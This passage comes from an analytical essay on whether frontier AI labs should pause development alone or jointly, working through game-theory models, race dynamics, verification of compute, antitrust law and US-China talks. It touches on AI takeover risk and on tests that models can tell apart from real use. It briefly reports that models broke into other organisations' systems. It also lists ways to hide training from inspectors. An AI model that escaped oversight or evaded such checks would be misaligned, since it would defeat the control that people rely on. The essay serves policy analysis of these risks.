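| You go on | 3 | 1 |

The tables differ only in the value of going on after the rival has stopped. It is 5 for a company that mainly wants the field to itself, and 3 for a company that thinks its own system could still cause a disaster. The second case is an assurance game, in which each company does best by copying the other, so they may both stop or both go on.

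If the leader publicly stops first in the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping, so it continues and the leader gets 0. In the assurance game, the rival gets 3 by continuing and 4 by stopping, so it stops too. Stopping first can therefore bring the rival along only in the assurance game, where the rival was willing to stop but feared being the only one.

The leader doesn't know whether its rival would follow if it stopped. Suppose each company gets 1 if both carry on, and the leader gets 4 if both stop and 0 if it stops alone. If the chance that the rival follows is q, stopping first is worth 4q on average, so it is the better choice when q is above 25 percent. Stopping first is riskier with several rivals, because a single one that carries on can undo the benefit. If the leader needs four rivals to follow, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of doing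 so, the chance that all four do is only 24 percent.

The leader would lose much less by testing this with a short pause. If it resumes as soon as it sees that nobody has followed, it might end up with 0.8 instead of 0, which makes the test worthwhile if the chance that rivals follow is above about 6 percent. But a pause of a few weeks gives rivals little time to respond and little reason to think the leader means it.

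Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also make cooperation possible, since a company that continues development today may lose its rival's cooperation later. With the numbers above, two companies that each pause only while the other does can sustain the pause if the chance of another round is at least 25 percent. But each must be able to see whether the other has paused. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic added that whoever continued while the others paused could inherit the lead. If that lead were permanent, there would be no later round in which rivals could respond by withdrawing their cooperation.

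Anthropic was describing something close to a prisoner's dilemma. A higher risk of disaster might change that, because with the payoffs in Grace's games, the arms race becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 45 percent. Which game a company is in therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### What Altman and Hassabis have said

Supporters of a lone pause often point out that Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did. Taken at face value, those remarks mean both men are in the assurance game.

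These promises are weak evidence, because a company in the prisoner's dilemma has every reason to make them too. It gains four points if its rival stops, whatever it does itself, and it gives up nothing by promising until the rival has acted. Even a company in the assurance game that intended to go on would rather have its rival stop, since it would then get 3 points instead of 1.

The condition is also hard to meet, because "the others" may include Chinese developers or a company that never agrees to anything. TechTrenches called Anthropic's conditional offer in June "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

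Altman and Hassabis have been vaguer more recently. On 12 September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Neither promised a particular slowdown. Earlier in the year, Semafor reported, Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI similarly said in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

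OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment, which doesn't depend on what rivals do. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit on capability should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not.

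Such statements would be more useful if the speaker named the companies that count as "the others", the length of the pause and the proof he would accept. Rivals could then try to meet the condition, and everyone could check whether he kept his word.

### Racing to the precipice

The two games allow only stopping or going on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) lets each company choose how careful to be, and its result about short leads is discouraging.

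In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

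Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and it would then get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It is content to stay behind as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which works out as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. Its caution is proportional to its lead.

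The model doesn't measure leads in months, but we can convert months into its units. If dropping every precaution would save a company four months, a one-month lead is a Δ of 0.25.

| Leader's lead | Safe if enmity is 1 | Safe if enmity is 0.5 | Safe if enmity is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| One month | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Two months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Four months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

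*Chance that the leader's AI is safe. The conversion into months is illustrative.*

With the leads that American companies have over one another, the outcome depends heavily on how much they mind losing. A company that would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own has little reason to cut corners to win. If it sees a rival's victory as a catastrophe, it will be afraid to take precautions even with a two-month lead.

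#### If the leader commits to caution

Armstrong and colleagues look for safety levels that no team wants to change on its own. They don't consider a leader that commits to full caution in advance, but the result can be worked out from their rules. With a one-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.5. If it committed to 1, the second company could win with a level just under 0.75, and would do so. The leader would lose the race, but the winning AI would have an almost 75 percent chance of being safe, instead of 50 percent.

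In this two-company race, a leader that commits to caution makes the world safer if its lead, Δ, is less than e/(1 + e), where e is enmity. When enmity is 0.5, that threshold is about six weeks. With a longer lead, the leader would have been careful enough anyway, and giving way to its rival makes the world less safe.

A third company close behind can undo this gain. Once the leader has dropped out of contention, the second company has to worry about the third, and the short gap between them limits how careful it can be. A close third company is the more likely case in 2026, because several American companies are within three months of one another.

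#### How many rivals, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). The safety level is capped at 1 in both cases. The table gives the resulting risk when μ is 1, so the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as dropping all precautions.

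| What the companies know | Two companies, enmity 1 | Five companies, enmity 1 | Two companies, enmity 0.5 | Five companies, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.*

More competitors mean more risk, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each company knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two companies and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak companies take chances and the winner among more companies is less likely to be weak.

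Ignorance is safest throughout, because a company that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble on catching up. We derived the formulas again and they hold up, but Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate one result. They say that at an enmity of 1 companies are safer if they know only their own capability than if they know everybody's. The first two columns show that the two risks are equal until μ passes 1.

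This bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores even though NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes them as commercially sensitive. If every company published its scores, they would move from the second row towards the third. For two companies with an enmity of 0.5, that lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent if μ is 1, but raises it from 19 to 23 percent if μ is 2. Publishing scores may still be worthwhile for a reason outside the model, since companies that can't see one another's progress will find it hard to agree on anything. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

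The model also fixes enmity from the start, so a company has no way to change another's mind. In practice, a leader's conduct might lower a rival's enmity. If restraint persuaded a rival that the leader's success would be tolerable, and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that a leader one month ahead builds a safe AI could rise from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest slower ways to reduce enmity, such as sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

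### A pause as a signal

People on AI safety forums argued in 2026 that a pause by Anthropic would change what others believe. They said that if a company with so much to lose stopped out of fear, governments would become afraid too, and rivals would find it hard to continue as before.

Supporters of a pause cite the reaction to Claude Mythos. After Anthropic withheld the model in April, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute, which one supporter had thought unlikely. That supporter believed the decision to withhold the model caused more of the alarm than the model's hacking skill did.

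In one proposal, Anthropic would halt all work on capabilities for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask the other labs to join. The pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to join would be enormous. Meta, Musk's company and the Chinese developers might refuse, but the assumption is that they could not catch up much in three months. Measured lags support that assumption for the Chinese developers, but less well for the American ones, some of which may be only a month or two behind.

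This kind of signal persuades people only if a company that didn't believe in the danger would lose too much by sending it. Suspicion was already high in September, when David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

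The November delay was a weak signal by this standard. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, partly because index funds had to buy them. Even a company with no worries about safety might have been glad to announce a six-week delay under those conditions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would spend the delay on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay now that Amodei had announced it so publicly.

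#### Objections to a lone pause

Critics say that Anthropic could pause alone only once. If nobody followed, it would have lost its position, its staff would have scattered, and its next warning would be taken less seriously. They also think its pause would be very unlikely to set off a worldwide one. In terms of the assurance game, they put q well below 25 percent and reject the idea that the leader could resume without losing much.

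How much a company would lose by slowing down alone is disputed. Supporters recall that Anthropic seemed to gain customers after it refused to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes. But customers could admire that decision and still get the best product, whereas a long pause would leave them with an ageing one. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down unsettled some startups that build on their models. The pledges also made people outside Silicon Valley and Washington more alert to the risks. According to TechTrenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

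Losing revenue could hurt safety too, because revenue pays for the computing power that safety researchers use. A supporter of the pause answered that experiments on existing models cost much less than training new ones, and guessed that Anthropic could afford them for six to 12 months.

In the spring, a writer on one of these forums published an imaginary news report in which Anthropic paused with almost no explanation and several governments quickly responded with a joint statement. The most useful criticism was that governments were unlikely to respond this way to a company that offered so little evidence. Critics compared the imagined announcement to the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" and produced no proof, and he was back within days.

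One critic described a pause that might work better. Anthropic would first try every repair it could think of and show that none had worked. It would learn through private contacts whether other labs were seeing the same problem. Government testers and independent evaluators would then confirm the evidence, and Anthropic would present it to the other labs before asking legislators to require every lab to stop. Rivals would be responding to proof that their own models were dangerous, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in a way that one company's example alone probably couldn't.

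By this measure the November delay, which no incident had prompted, told rivals something about Anthropic's standards but very little about the danger.

Lawmakers also seem to have been more alarmed by a warning from one researcher, Coxon, than by a company's six-week delay. After the company's announcement, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But he and Senator Sanders already had a bill to do that, and he was arguing that Amodei's proposals were too weak. By contrast, in the days after Coxon's resignation in September, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI.

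### What rivals have copied

On 12 September Amodei published his essay committing Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee. Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later, and an hour and a half after that Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

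This is the best evidence that one company's example can move another. But OpenAI may already have been ready to do something similar, since Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks. Musk and Hassabis praised the essay but did not make the commitment.

Companies adopted the promise faster than they put it into practice. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators a month after METR started work at Anthropic, and on narrower terms. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

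Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the practice is worth spreading in this form. He objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them do will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects something closer to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

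Letting evaluators in takes staff time and risks embarrassment, but it doesn't slow a company's research much. The record is different for slowdowns, which delay research more.

| Date (2026) | Who held back | How | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Withheld Mythos | OpenAI released a comparable model 16 days later |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training | Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which followed its own incidents |
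| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its best models | No reported pause in response |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining and began a 14-day wait | OpenAI proposed shared limits but announced no new delay |

The August case looks most like imitation, but both companies had reason enough to pause after finding in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Nolan calls Anthropic the second leading lab to *reveal* that it had paused, and OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit this.

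By early December 2026, no company had publicly slowed down because a rival had. Each case is a poor test, since the pauses were short, rivals often learned of them late, and the November delay was only days old. OpenAI may also have felt that it had already done its share in September. Still, a company that wanted to follow had four chances, and the announcements so far give no reason to put q high.

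### The "race to the top"

Amodei's theory of how one company influences the others, which he calls the "race to the top", predicts something like this pattern. In his November essay, he explains that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody builds an unsafe one.

He describes three ways this happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once somebody has published them. Talented people prefer to work for responsible companies, which pushes other companies to match them. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can better oversee the whole industry. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training a model to follow a written set of principles.

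The same theory explains why a slowdown is harder to spread. Competition encourages companies to copy a better training method or a popular hiring policy, but discourages them from copying a pause, which would make them less competitive unless enough recruits and customers rewarded it.

Published safety policies show that one company's restraint can influence others but can also give way to competition. OpenAI issued a policy within three months of Anthropic's first, and lawmakers in several places later built on such policies, as the policies' supporters had hoped. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of its competitors.

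thezvi thinks candidates may cite a practice mainly because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, and its rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters for hiring. He expects the effect to be good in most cases.

A more serious problem is that the race to the top works best for the company in front. That company can do more to raise the others' standards but, as Amodei concedes, it also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

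We assumed earlier that a month of safety work cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points. If Anthropic's lead brings the danger threshold one month closer, the practices that rivals copy from it must cut the risk by more than two points to outweigh that. Nobody has measured how much the evaluators, published methods and safety policies reduce the risk, or how much sooner the threshold might arrive because of the race that thezvi says Anthropic's lead provokes.

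According to UA.News, Amodei hopes competitors will adopt the delay and the 14-day wait, but he writes that only a law can make sure every company complies.

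## What would a joint slowdown gain, and who would have to join?

Anthropic's six-week delay gave its rivals, some of which may be only a month or two behind, time to catch up. If those rivals had also delayed their training runs by six weeks, none of them would have gained on Anthropic or each other, and only developers that didn't delay would have come closer.

The rule for a leader that pauses alone therefore applies to a group too. The group gains at most as much time as its lead over the most advanced developer that hasn't agreed to slow down. Suppose the second company is two months behind the leader and the most advanced company outside the group is seven months behind. The leader gains up to two months by pausing alone, or up to seven if every company less than seven months behind pauses with it.

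### What each new member adds

The table assumes four American companies, the last of them four months behind the leader, and two Chinese developers that are seven and nine months behind.

| Who pauses | Nearest developer still working | Most time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | Second American company | 2 months |
| The first two American companies | Third American company | 3 months |
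| The first three | Fourth American company | 4 months |
| All four | First Chinese developer | 7 months |
| All four and the first Chinese developer | Second Chinese developer | 9 months |

*Illustrative lags. Each outsider goes on working at its old speed.*

The second and third companies each add a month to the gain, and the fourth adds three because nobody is close behind it. But if the second company refused, the pause would gain only two months even if everyone else in the table joined. Whichever company joins last can bargain hard, because the others gain little without it and it would take the lead if they paused for long.

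Chinese developers' lag, which measurements in 2026 put at four to nine months, limits how much time an agreement among American companies alone could gain. Such an agreement could gain more if Chinese developers slowed down once they had no new American models to learn from. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It concludes that one country acting alone can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

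An American agreement might reach the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but only by using up the country's whole lead. A government that insisted on staying three months ahead of China could use only four months of the seven-month lead in the example.

Slowing down would make this lead last longer without adding to it, as it does for a single company. At three-quarters speed, the four American companies would stay ahead for 28 months but gain only seven months.

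### A common stopping day or a common ceiling

Companies that slow down together also have to decide how to share the loss. If they all stop on the same day, a company two months behind will still be two months behind when work resumes. If they instead agree on a ceiling, a level of capability that nobody may pass, the followers keep working until they reach it. With the ceiling at the leader's present level, the leader in the example would lose its lead over the second company in two months and over the fourth company in four months. Leaders will probably prefer a common stopping day, and the other companies a ceiling.

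OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is a kind of ceiling, since companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each agreed level. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman and Brockman warned that AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, a reason that applies even to well-behaved systems. If the leader had to wait at a level while it improved its safeguards, its rivals would catch up.

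Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. It would apply only to significantly stronger models, and an agency could extend it, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. This would spread the loss more evenly because all the American companies would wait, and only foreign developers would gain. Lifland estimates a delay of up to five months, which suggests that such a law would use up much of the lead over China, though probably not all of it.

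### The proposals

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, proposed that a failed test should trigger the pause. As Felstead describes the scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, look for ways to contain it, and resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

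The scheme suits companies that are close together, because a rival two months behind will soon have a model with the same capability. It also lets them continue while their models are harmless. But it relies on tests that models can't recognize as tests, which OpenAI's testers did not have for GPT-6 Astra.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark proposed stricter conditions in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. If the means to verify this existed, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause when others did. Any agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark left all three questions open, though Alaga and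 Schuett answer the first two.

On those conditions, a pact among American companies would not be enough. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also asked the US government to support an international effort. In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way. Democratic governments would separately try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The companies could start without those agreements.

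AI Futures Project also thinks it may be good to start domestically, and its four options for doing so are the most specific rules anyone has offered.

- A pause: companies stop improving their frontier models, including the ones they use internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
- Fixed shares of computing power: companies spend at least 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities.
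- Old models only: companies may use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk: independent assessors estimate how likely each company's work is to cause a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum.

It recommends starting with the simplest option and choosing either the second or the third, but not both. The second would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. An inspector can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that did capabilities research in public would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor.

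The AI Futures Project assumes that this published work would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of computing power. If a company now uses half its computing power on capabilities, the rule would cut the effective share to 10 percent. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the company's research would run at about 45 percent of its old speed. A seven-month lead over a parallel rival would then last nearly 13 months.

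The risk limit is harder to set. In one example, AI Futures Project supposes that developers working at full speed would take a year and a half to get from AI that writes all their code to AI that beats the best human experts. It puts the chance of an AI takeover in that period at 75 percent, and thinks a limit of about 1 percent a month might cut it to 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. But a slowdown is meant to lengthen the period, and over two and a half years the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. A longer slowdown would need a lower monthly limit.

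Some people doubt there is time for any of this. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks industry agreements, federal laws and treaties would all be better than one company stopping, but might take years. Irving wants companies to stop now, partly because each company that stops makes it easier for the next. Ya Libnan reported that Congress had passed no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

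### Catching a cheat in time

If one company secretly carries on while the others have stopped, it gains a month on them every month. A company that was one month behind would take the lead after a month. It could hide its work better by using only some of its chips. Under the square-root assumption, a company using a quarter of its computing power still works at half its normal speed.

| Share of its computing power a cheat secretly uses | Its speed | If it starts 1 month behind | If it starts 2 months behind | If it starts 7 months behind |
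|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 month | 2 months | 7 months |
| Half | 71% | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | 9.9 months |
| A quarter | 50% | 2 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| A tenth | 32% | 3.2 months | 6.3 months | 22 months |

*Time until the cheat overtakes companies that have stopped.*

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a cheating American company within weeks. Suppose they check each company once a month and need two weeks to be sure of their findings, and the other companies then need two weeks to restart. A company that started cheating the day after a check could work for two months before the others resumed. If it had been one month behind, it would then be one month ahead. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would be too slow, although METR wasn't looking for a secret training run.

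Inspectors based permanently at the companies would remove the wait for the next check. A cheater would still gain something, and it would gain more once AI did most of the research. If research ran at five times today's speed, two months of cheating would produce as much progress as ten months does now.

In an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would have more time to detect cheating. If a Chinese developer seven months behind cheated at full speed, the Americans would stay ahead for seven months. China would have the opposite worry, because an American company that secretly continued would extend a lead it already had, and no change in who was ahead would reveal the cheating. The side that is behind may therefore need thorough inspections more than the side that is ahead.

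Catching a cheater is useful only if the others can do something about it. Under a private agreement, their main remedy is to resume work, whereas a government can impose fines and stop the training run. AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how American companies use their computing power.

### What inspectors could look at

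Chips are the easiest thing to count, since few companies make them. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the leading designers and TSMC of Taiwan as the dominant manufacturer. He thinks nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring this supply chain. He also reports that the world's AI computing capacity has more than quadrupled each year. At that rate, inspectors who registered only chips made from now on would cover at least three-quarters of all capacity within a year.

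Inspectors who know where the chips are can't tell from that alone what they are being used for, because companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers. But training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could detect this difference in traffic with network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines. Engineers could also alter data centres so that their chips could run models but not train large ones.

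AI Futures Project wants governments to develop these tools soon. If they agreed to a pause before the tools were ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily. It thinks inspectors with legal authority would be enough to enforce rules within the United States. An agreement between countries would need stronger hardware checks, because a state can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't.

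Even with good tools, companies would have ways round a ban on training.

- A company could stockpile training data before the pause and use it afterwards.
- It could pay another firm to generate data with its models, count this as serving a customer, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations.
- Its researchers could go on finding more efficient methods by thinking and running small experiments, which hardly any check on chips would reveal.

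Some chips may also be "dark compute", AI Futures Project's name for chips that no inspector knows about. The amount an agreement could tolerate depends on how far behind the developer hiding it is. In the table, a developer that is seven months behind and works on a hidden tenth of its chips needs 22 months to overtake.

Inspectors inside the companies could check things that chips and cables can't show, such as what researchers are working on. Trade secrets have already complicated the arrangements of 2026, and they would be even more sensitive if rivals inspected one another. AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as inspectors, because a company can delete them once they have reported. Both sides would first have to trust the AI inspectors.

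### Would an agreement be legal?

American companies that signed a strict agreement to pause might violate the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds outright, especially agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead thinks courts could treat a joint pause this second way, since it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

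Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any deal.

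The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. The risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact carries the most risk because, as Felstead points out, the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make it work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Short lags make this problem worse, because companies a month apart need the checks and penalties most.

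On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the essay and the rival executives' public replies amounted to a deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object if each company decides on its own to slow down.

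Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the case was still before a judge in San Francisco in mid-November. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared warnings about threats lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. Former antitrust officials Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter say companies need no exemption to work together on safety. The White House Accord that the companies signed in September gives them no immunity.

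The companies might win in court, since their chief executives only praised one another in public and none promised the others a particular slowdown. But a stricter agreement would be easier to challenge. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court, triple damages and separate cases by state prosecutors would deter a company's lawyers whatever the eventual ruling.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by requiring companies to stop when their models cross a set threshold, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Samuel Hammond, whose August post Zvi quotes, would use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the government can approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect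 them from antitrust claims. The companies would form a consortium that paid for independent checks and enforced coordinated delays. Hammond would turn to China only after the companies had solved the problem at home.

Either route needs support in Washington. David Sacks, who in September suspected a bid for regulatory capture, says that startups couldn't afford Amodei's rules, though large companies could. But Amodei's five principles apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, not to everyone who adapts a small model for a business. That limit answers much of the complaint about cost, but it leaves out the smaller downloadable models that also worry safety advocates.

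### Would it be a gift to Beijing?

Many opponents of pacing say that China would use an American slowdown to take the lead, and Amodei shares that worry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) mocks the idea that China would legislate a speed limit too. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he also says that AI needs watching.

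Supporters of an American slowdown think the American lead is large enough to allow one. mtslive, in *America First*, points out that the case for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake, and asks whether the United States could pace AI alone. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, because Chinese developers that caught up would not push the frontier forward very far. AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake, and that China might choose to regulate as well. The American risk limit could become stricter if China adopted similar rules and looser if China sped up.

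How good this answer is depends on how long the slowdown lasts. By nearly every estimate, the United States would still be ahead after a three-month pause, but it probably wouldn't be after two years. If a large training run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, Washington would have to order a restart at least three months before Chinese developers caught up to stay ahead. To time that, it would need to know how good their unreleased models were, which it could learn only through spying or an agreement with China.

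### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks were to take place by November. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, in official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing has since called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

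Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to help both sides avoid misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned both sides to have no illusions about their differences. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

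None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other. The incident channel might help in a later deal, since governments that suspected cheating would need a quick way to ask about it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI. Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed the call on 30 November, the day Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals.

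American experts disagree about whether China would ever accept limits. Goldstein thinks it unlikely, and says China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more hopeful. It argues that trade restrictions failed to control American firms in China because commercial ties were already too strong. By contrast, governments could reach frontier AI laboratories directly, because the two countries have only about two dozen and most have links to the state. The essay warns that this will become harder as commercial networks grow. The small number of laboratories makes an agreement easier to police, but it doesn't show that either government wants one.

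China would have reason to object to an agreement to stop on a common day, which would fix its position several months behind the United States while American export controls kept limiting its supply of chips. A common ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up, so Washington would object to it. Chinese officials have long criticised American technology restrictions as Cold War thinking. Babic and Wong (2026), the second of whom teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, call the "AI race" a misnomer and fault Amodei for stressing safety at home while encouraging talk of an arms race abroad.

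Other critics think the problem is wider than two countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei describes a danger to everyone but would begin with rules made by democracies. It calls for the United Nations to start a process on verification before the next big advance in capability, with an important role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. If a pause can last only until the nearest developer outside it catches up, countries without frontier developers add no time to it, but they could still matter to its enforcement if they make chips or host data centres.

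### Export controls and the price of a longer lead

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Anthropic argues that export controls are part of the reason democracies have a large lead in computing power. The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee, and such sales now require a licence.

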